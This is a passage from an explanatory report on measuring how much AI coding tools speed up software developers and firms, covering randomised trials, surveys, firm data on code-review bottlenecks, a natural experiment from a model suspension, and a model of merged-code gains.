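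Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the finished tasks would be easier in the group without AI, which would make AI look worse. The quality of some developers' work also differed between the two groups, for example because they wrote more tests or documentation in one. Developers who ran agents in the background could also have reported too much or too little time.

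METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speedup for these developers, and that the data are very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown. A lower bound is plausible because the missing developers and tasks are the ones with the largest expected speedups, but errors in quality and reported time could have made the estimate too high.

METR's released data allow a rough check on how much the missing tasks matter. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, also found an overall saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD estimated this difference by adding a term to the equation so that β could differ between the two kinds of task. The estimated savings for individual developers went up to 25%.

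The pattern fits the 2025 trial, where the slowdown disappeared on the tasks with the largest forecast savings. But TFD reported no confidence intervals, and chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, favouring cut-offs that gave larger differences. A team that wants to compare kinds of task should choose the cut-off before seeing the results. It also needs about four times as many tasks to measure the difference in effect between two equal-sized groups as precisely as the overall effect.

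TFD then tried to adjust for the missing data by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing. It assigned the missing tasks a saving about seven percentage points above average, and the missing developers the saving of the best developer in the sample. This raised the overall figure to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high speedup and warned that no such adjustment can replace data that were never collected. Half is probably too much, since METR thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks. The 30% to 50% figure in METR's survey is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld.

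METR has proposed several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to accept more work without AI. Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole trial would give them less reason to hold back particular tasks. However, more developers might refuse to join, and differences between developers would make the effect harder to detect. METR could also give everyone the same task.

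### Two models on the same task

METR piloted the same-task design in November 2026. It randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR reported that the Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 active hours, a speedup of 1.8 times.

This design avoids some of the repeat study's problems. Participants could not hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. Because the researchers compared the time needed to reach the same performance, participants couldn't appear faster by doing worse work.

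However, the ratio depends on how progress slows. If the Opus 4.6 group improved the script very little in its last three hours, a slightly better script would have put the Fable 5 group hours ahead. A team using this design should report the difference in performance at eight hours as well as the difference in time.

The result also comes from a single task with a clear score, which an agent can check by running the script. Agents do well at this kind of work. The models might differ less on a maintainer's task, with unstated conventions and a strict reviewer. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research.

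Most importantly, the pilot compared two models and had no group working without AI. If people with Opus 4.6 took 20% longer than they would have by hand, people with Fable 5 would have saved 33%. If Opus 4.6 saved them 20%, Fable 5 would have saved 56%. The pilot is good evidence that a better model can save time on such a task, but it can't show how much time AI saves compared with working by hand.

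### Asking people instead

Surveys cost much less to run than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Speed and value differ because people change what they work on. METR (2026) distinguishes old tasks, which people would do in a typical day before AI, from new tasks, which they do once they have it. It expects that

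speedup on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speedup on new tasks

Suppose a developer used to spend a 40-hour week on 20 fixes, at two hours each. With AI, a fix takes 1.6 hours, so all 20 take 32 hours. The developer uses the other eight hours to build eight small dashboards, which would have taken ten hours each by hand. Without AI, this work would have taken 120 hours, so the developer can truthfully report being three times as fast. But the fixes are only 1.25 times as fast, and if a dashboard is worth three quarters of a fix, the week's work is worth only 1.3 times as much as before.

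People can therefore report a large speedup in a survey even if they judge their time perfectly. This affects trials too. METR thinks the tasks in both of its trials were plausibly somewhere between old and new, because developers chose them when they were already using AI.

People also misjudge how much time they save. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated the saving by about 40 percentage points. Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time. If a reported saving of that size were overestimated by the same amount, the actual saving would be about 27%. This calculation only illustrates how much the error could matter, because nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same. METR knows of no other study that compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

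The survey has further weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of ten times or more. It could see published work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

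A team can learn more from a survey by asking the same people the same question every few months. Respondents in 2026 estimated that their gain was 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times a year later, but they gave both answers at once, so the increase depends on their memory of 2025. METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people doing the work.

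Transcripts of agent sessions are another substitute. METR's *Notes* list an analysis in which Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from METR's technical staff to look for an upper limit on the productivity gain. To estimate the time saved from a transcript, a researcher has to guess how long the work would have taken by hand and compare that with the time the person spent on the session. The estimate will usually be too high, because people choose tasks that suit the agent, including some they would never have done by hand, and because the transcript leaves out later review and repairs.

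An upper limit can still help reject a claim. If a team's transcripts limit the possible speedup to 1.5 times, its manager can discount a report that everyone is working three times as fast. But the limit can't confirm a speedup, since the true value could be anywhere below it.

Published studies share some of these problems. In their review of 45 studies, Wittig and Mailach sorted the results of explicit productivity studies by how the researchers obtained them.

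| Type of result | Number | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers perceived | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Objective measures | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% |

The remaining results were mixed. The wording of the questions could explain part of the gap. A developer who disagrees that AI improves their productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed them down, and the researcher can't tell which. The two rows also cover different outcomes, which could explain part of the gap, and several results often come from the same study.

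Wittig and Mailach couldn't calculate an average speedup in their review because the studies measured even task completion time in incompatible ways, from seconds to ratings on a scale. They could compare only the direction of the results. The studies also offered little evidence about who benefits. They found 44 factors that might have influenced the results, such as experience and task complexity, but 21 of these appeared only in the 2025 METR trial.

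### Testing one change at a time

A team that switches to a new model, adds a context file and turns on fast mode in the same week won't know which change helped. To find out, it can randomly assign tasks to two versions of its set-up that differ in only one respect.

| Change | What differs | What stays the same | What to log besides total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable model | The model | Scaffold, context file | Usable rate, repair time |
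| Lower latency | Standard or fast mode | Model, effort setting | Attended waiting |
| More inference compute | Effort setting or number of attempts | Model, scaffold | Waiting, review time, token cost |
| Better prompts or scaffold | One template, context file or scaffold | Model, effort setting | Prompting time, repair time |
| Fine-tuning | Tuned or untuned model | Search tools, context file | Usable rate, preparation time |

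The two versions have to run during the same weeks. If the team uses the old version in May and the new one in June, the results will also reflect any changes in the tasks, the codebase or the provider's service. For fine-tuning, the comparison in the table measures only the effect of the training, not whether the tuned model beats a current general one.

The effects of some changes carry over from one task to the next. A developer who has learned to write good specifications will still have that skill on tasks randomly assigned to the old method. To test training in prompting, the team can instead randomise developers and train half of them a month later than the rest. This needs more developers, because each one counts towards only one side of the comparison during that month.

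Many single changes save too little time to be detectable in total task time. If fast mode cuts attended waiting from five minutes to two on a task that takes 100 minutes, the team would need about 13,000 tasks to detect the 3% saving. If the team measures the waiting directly, around 90 tasks are enough, assuming waits typically vary by about five minutes from task to task. The team can then put the measured waiting, usable rate and repair time into the break-even formula to estimate the overall effect. It should log all three even when it expects only one to change, because a developer who waits less might also plan the next prompt less carefully.

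A team can test two changes on the same tasks. For each task, it flips one coin to decide whether to use fast mode and another to decide whether to use the context file. Every task contributes to both estimates, so the team needs no more tasks than it would to test one change. Finding out whether either change makes the other more effective takes about four times as many tasks for the same precision.

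Developers are more likely to accept a trial like this, because they can use AI on every task. But one version of a tool may be faster than another while both are slower than working by hand. A team that wants to know whether AI saves time still needs to do some tasks without it, chosen by the same random procedure.

Another approach is to keep a fixed set of tasks for comparing models as they come out. A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests about 50 tasks that take an average of an hour with AI, at a cost of roughly $10,000 for each new model. Engineers would swap tasks so that a fast engineer doesn't always get the newest model and nobody repeats a task they remember. The times without AI would be estimates, so comparisons between models would be more reliable than comparisons with working by hand.

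If times varied as much as in the 2025 trial, the team could detect a saving of about 30% from one model to the next with 50 tasks per model. With three engineers on each task, it could detect a saving of about 18%. It would also have to keep the tasks private, since the solutions might otherwise end up in a later model's training data.

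## Checking whether more work gets finished

A trial can show that developers finish tasks sooner without showing that their company delivers more software. The postcode fix took 34 minutes of work, according to its log entry. Suppose the developer submitted it on Monday morning, a colleague reviewed it on Wednesday and the company released it on Friday. The person who reported the bug would have waited four days, and halving the developer's time would have shortened that wait by 17 minutes.

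METR's trials did not count time spent waiting for a reviewer, so a company that wants to know whether it finishes more work has to look at the other stages too.

### Coding is one stage of several

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time between deciding to build something and releasing it, and review takes 20%. The other half is spent deciding what to build, testing it and releasing it. The table shows what happens if coding becomes twice as fast, and what happens if reviews then take 49% longer. The 49% figure comes from a study of 718 firms, described below.

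| Stage | Before | Coding twice as fast | Reviews also 49% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Review | 20 | 20 | 29.8 |
| Everything else | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 94.8 |

Doubling the speed of coding cuts the total by 15%, but the longer reviews shrink the saving to about 5%. In general, if coding has a share *a* of the total and becomes *k* times faster, while review has a share *b* and takes a fraction *v* longer, the saving is

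*a*(1 − 1/*k*) − *b*·*v*

In this example, reviews that took 75% longer would cancel the whole saving. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the longer reviews would limit the saving to about 20%.

Some engineers already see code review as a bigger limit than writing code. The technology publisher O'Reilly cites a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic. Fung said that writing code and tests rarely slowed the team any more, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In that survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

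The gain also shrinks between writing code and releasing it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarises a study of GitHub developers in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), also looked at four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

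### What happened at 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed the whole process inside companies. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data covered about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and updates in Jira, a task management program.

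Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers compared how work changed at each firm after adoption with how it changed over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. This isolates the effect of AI only if work in both groups would have changed in the same way without it. Chen and Stratton argue that it would have, because the time a firm needs for security checks, legal approval and pilots has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

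| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, possibly by chance | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, possibly by chance | +23% |
| Finished issues and projects | No significant rise | No significant rise |

An issue counted as finished only once its code was in use. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work. Firms might have taken on larger issues, which would have hidden a gain, so the researchers trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

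Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. The AI-written article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026) reports that, in their data, review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to 25%.

As a rough estimate based on these averages, a firm that used to submit 100 pull requests, 87 of which needed no changes, would now submit 123, 92 of which needed none. The number sent back would rise from 13 to 31, so most of the extra pull requests would add to the reviewers' work before they added anything to the product.

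The pull requests did not get larger, so reviewers did not have more to read in each one. The drafts may have been worse, or the reviewers may have been stricter. One junior engineer said their company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and that person looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. A more reliable model would help with poor drafts, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for approval unless the company also relaxed its rule.

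Jellyfish suggests other explanations in a post about an earlier version of the study. Developers may have spent the time they saved writing more tests or cleaning up old code, which would be useful but would not increase the number of issues they finished. Firms may also have avoided using AI for their most important work.

Chen and Stratton have since revised the paper. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes the November version, which covers 655 firms up to August 2026. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 36% and resolved issues by 13.7%. The increase in resolved issues is borderline statistically significant and exceeds the 12% ceiling in the August version. Better agents in the five added months may have raised the estimate, but the sample of firms also changed. The newer data suggest that some of the extra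 code becomes finished work.

### Elapsed time or reviewers' hours

The 49% is almost certainly elapsed time, not labour. It appears to be the August estimate of the increase in time between submitting a pull request and getting it approved, which the revised version puts at 56%. The researchers separately estimated that the labour spent on review rose by 43%. The 49% therefore belongs in the delivery-time example above. Replacing it with 56% would lower the saving there from 5.2% to 3.8%. Neither the 49% nor the 56% measures how many more hours reviewers need.

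Elapsed time can rise much faster than labour because pull requests queue. Suppose a reviewer can handle 20 pull requests a week and receives 15. If they arrive at random and the time each review takes also varies randomly, the average time from submission to approval, in weeks, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (20 − 15) = 0.2

That is one working day. If AI raises submissions by 23%, to about 18.5 a week, the average rises to more than three working days. The reviewer spends no longer on each pull request, and the team still finishes 23% more of them. Long waits are a sign that review is close to its limit, but finished work keeps growing until submissions exceed 20 a week.

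Coding labour also fell by an estimated 23% in the revised study. If a team used to spend 100 hours a week on coding and 20 on review, the same percentage changes would leave it with 77 and 29 hours, a total saving of 12%. If the team also resolved 13.7% more issues, the labour per issue would fall by 22%. AI can therefore save labour even though each code change takes longer to get through review. But if the team used to spend one hour on review for every two on coding, the extra review would cancel almost all the hours saved on coding.

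Firms cannot easily add reviewers, because 83% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output would grow 58% by 2031 if review continued at its current pace, and 341% if it sped up as quickly as coding. These projections depend on assumptions that span five years, but they illustrate how much more output the same coding tools could produce if review also became faster.

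### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The data from firms compare having agents with not having them. They don't measure whether a better agent gets more work done, but an export ban created an unusual chance to study that. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US government directive cut off access for all customers for 19 days. Most users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software issues.

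Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked the public pull requests of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days, and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5 in a pull request. Hua could tell which model a developer had used because Claude Code can add a line naming the model to a pull request.

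The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Fable 5 users. For example, if the share of pull requests merged had fallen by three percentage points among Fable 5 users during the suspension and by one point in the comparison group, the estimated effect of losing Fable 5 would be a fall of two points. Hua also adjusted for each developer's usual merge rate and for the calendar day, and averaged two comparisons, one between the suspension and the days before it and one between the suspension and the two weeks after it.

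In a second analysis, Hua compared developers' pull requests in the week before a model release with those in the week after. The analysis covered 1,208 developers who switched models at one of five upgrades, such as Opus 4.7 to 4.8. The table gives the changes with their 95% confidence intervals. Some of the upgrade figures include a sixth upgrade and a comparison with developers who did not switch.

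| Outcome | With access to Fable 5 | After model upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within one hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | +0.8 points (−2.1 to +3.8) |
| Pull requests merged per week | Not estimated | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |
| Failed an automated check | Not estimated | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |

The developers opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. None of these changes is statistically significant, and the developers did not slow down noticeably without the model. The suspension is stronger evidence than an ordinary comparison of users, because the developers did not choose when to lose access.

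But the merge rate had little room to rise. Before the release, Fable 5 users merged 92.7% of their pull requests within seven days, so the rate could have risen by at most 7.3 points. Before the upgrades, 84% of the developers who later switched had merged everything they submitted that week. Hua therefore also checked two outcomes with more room to improve. About 75% of pull requests were merged within an hour, and 19% of pull requests with automated checks failed at least one. Neither share improved detectably.

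A more serious problem is that developers usually merged their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, they merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in this study therefore means that a developer considered the work done, not that an independent reviewer, like the maintainers in METR's study, found the code good enough. The study cannot show whether a better model would relieve the review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found.

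Developers also had little time with Fable 5. It was first available for only three days, during which 82% of the group's pull requests mentioned it. After access returned, only 27% did, and Anthropic limited subscribers' use of it for the first week. Adjusting for how often developers used the model raises the estimate to +2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests mention the model in their description, so the developers in the study may have worked differently from most.

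### Saving time without merging more

A count of merged pull requests doesn't measure how hard each task was or how long it took. If a developer fixes a bug in 30 minutes with Fable 5 and would have needed an hour with Opus 4.8, the fix counts as one merged pull request either way. The weekly count rises only if the developer uses the saved half hour to finish something else.

Even then, the study could easily miss a moderate saving. If developers spent all their time on pull requests and used every minute saved for more of them, cutting the time per pull request by 8% would raise the weekly count by 8.7%, which is inside Hua's interval. Hua cites an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks in which each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. Anthropic's upgrades usually came about two months apart, so progress at that rate would save just over 1% per upgrade,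 which Hua's data could not distinguish from no saving.

METR's randomised pilot found a larger effect that is harder to reconcile, with people using Fable 5 needing about 45% less time than people using Opus 4.6. If Fable 5 had saved that much time on everything, and developers had used the time to submit more work, their output would have risen by about 80%. No increase close to that size followed when Hua's developers regained access. But most of them had fallen back on a model two versions newer than Opus 4.6, and the developers did not use Fable 5 for most of their work after it came back.

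The tasks also differed. METR's participants worked on a single long task, on which a better model could keep finding improvements. The median pull request in Hua's sample took less than half an hour from opening to merging. Hua suspects that developers mostly delegate work the older model can already do. On such tasks, the usable rate *p* in the break-even formula is already close to 100%, so a more reliable model can save time only by shortening attempts and repairs. Developers would gain more from a better model if they also gave it harder tasks, but their pull request descriptions suggest that they did not.

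### Eight times as much merged code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reached a much more optimistic conclusion from data on merged code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argued that AI had therefore probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

The simplest version of the argument treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning and writing. If coding used to take up a share β of researchers' time, code output rises by a factor M and the rest stays the same, total output rises by a factor

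U = M^β

Kwa sets β to one half, which gives √8, or about 2.8. Extra code has diminishing value in this formula because researchers don't do more planning and writing to go with it.

The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If other work strictly limited how much code was useful, researchers who spent half their time coding could use at most twice as much code, even if AI wrote it instantly. They actually merged eight times as much, so Kwa infers that the extra code was worth something to them. This assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps their research. Kwa accepts that they may not, since writing code with AI can be fun, and colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project.

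The estimate is more sensitive to other assumptions. The last two rows of the table are calculations with Kwa's simple formula.

| Assumption | Researchers' output, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Coding was half the work and all code is equally useful | 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up routine code much more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| The same, and AI code is also 1.83 times as wordy | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
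| Only 2.5 times as much useful code | 1.6 times |
| Coding was a third of the work | 2.0 times |

The figure of 1.83 is a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because code per person more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of it. The figure of 2.5 comes from Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who finds a doubling plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one measure. Kwa's own central estimate is also about 2.5 times.

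Kwa calls it pessimistic to assume that AI does not speed up the rest of the work, but the Harvard study suggests that AI can slow part of it down. If longer reviews added 20% to the time spent on everything besides coding, the estimate would fall from 2.8 to 2.6.

**Kwa's formula fits the firm data better than the headline numbers suggest.** It predicts that a 30% rise in code will raise output by 8% if coding is 30% of the work and by 14% if it is half. Chen and Stratton's August estimates could not rule out a rise in output of up to 12%. In the revised version, code rose by 44% and the estimated rise in output was 13.7%, within the 12% to 20% that the formula predicts. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how much more code people produce at Anthropic than at an average firm.

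The GitHub study is a harder test of the formula, which can match a 180% rise in coding activity and a 30% rise in releases only if coding is about a quarter of the work. At that share, eight times as much code would mean 1.7 times the output. Demirer and colleagues also estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.25. Kwa's model has a comparable measure for code and other work. If that elasticity were 0.3, producing eight times as much code would require AI to make coding about 114 times faster. Kwa considers this implausible and infers an elasticity of at least 0.5. The two elasticities measure slightly different things, but either Anthropic's researchers work very differently from most developers or much of their extra code adds little.

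Doubling researchers' output would also not double the pace of AI development, because that pace depends on computing power too. Kwa cites an estimate that making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make overall research and development 1.8 times as fast. This could explain why Anthropic said in April that the overall acceleration was well short of a doubling.

### What a team can track

A team needs at least one measure of finished work and enough detail about the earlier stages to see where work waits.

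| Measure | Question it helps answer | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues finished or features released per week | Does more work get done? | Splitting work into smaller issues |
| Days from start to release, by stage | Where does work wait? | Automatic approvals |
| Hours spent on review | Who pays for faster coding? | Short reviews that nobody logs |
| Share of pull requests sent back | Are drafts getting worse? | Stricter review rules |
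| Faults and reversed changes after release | Does review still catch errors? | Faults that take months to appear |

Lines of code, commits and pull requests are useful for seeing how much work is heading to reviewers, but should not count as finished work.

A rise in the number of open pull requests is an early sign of trouble, and the number takes seconds to check. When the queue is stable, the average time a pull request stays open equals the number open divided by the number closed per week. If a team has 30 open and closes 20 a week, each stays open for an average of a week and a half. If the number open settles at 45 and the team still closes 20 a week, the average rises to more than two weeks, and a faster coding agent would only make the queue longer.

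Time to approval needs particular care because, as Woodruff points out, a team can shorten it by making changes smaller and tests better or by letting one model approve another's work, and both look the same on a dashboard. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% said their organisation relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. A team that does this should track the faults found after release and have a person read a random sample of approved changes.

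Finished work is a noisy measure. Suppose a team resolves 20 issues a week, and the number varies only by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 13.7% rise, the gain in Chen and Stratton's revised study, it would need about 950 issues before the change and 950 after, or roughly 48 weeks of data for each period. A single team therefore can't tell within a quarter whether it has matched that gain. It can learn more from the time spent at each stage, which it can measure on every issue.

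A company with many teams can do better by randomly choosing which teams get a new tool first. With ten such teams in each group, it would collect enough issues in about five weeks, although differences between teams would make the results noisier. It can reduce this noise by comparing each team with its own earlier results, as Chen and Stratton did with firms.

Comparing the people who happen to use each tool is much less reliable. When Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August, developers had merged 91.7% of those that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. A manager relying on these figures might have cancelled Fable 5, the stronger model. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the difference shrank to 0.9 percentage points and could easily have been chance.
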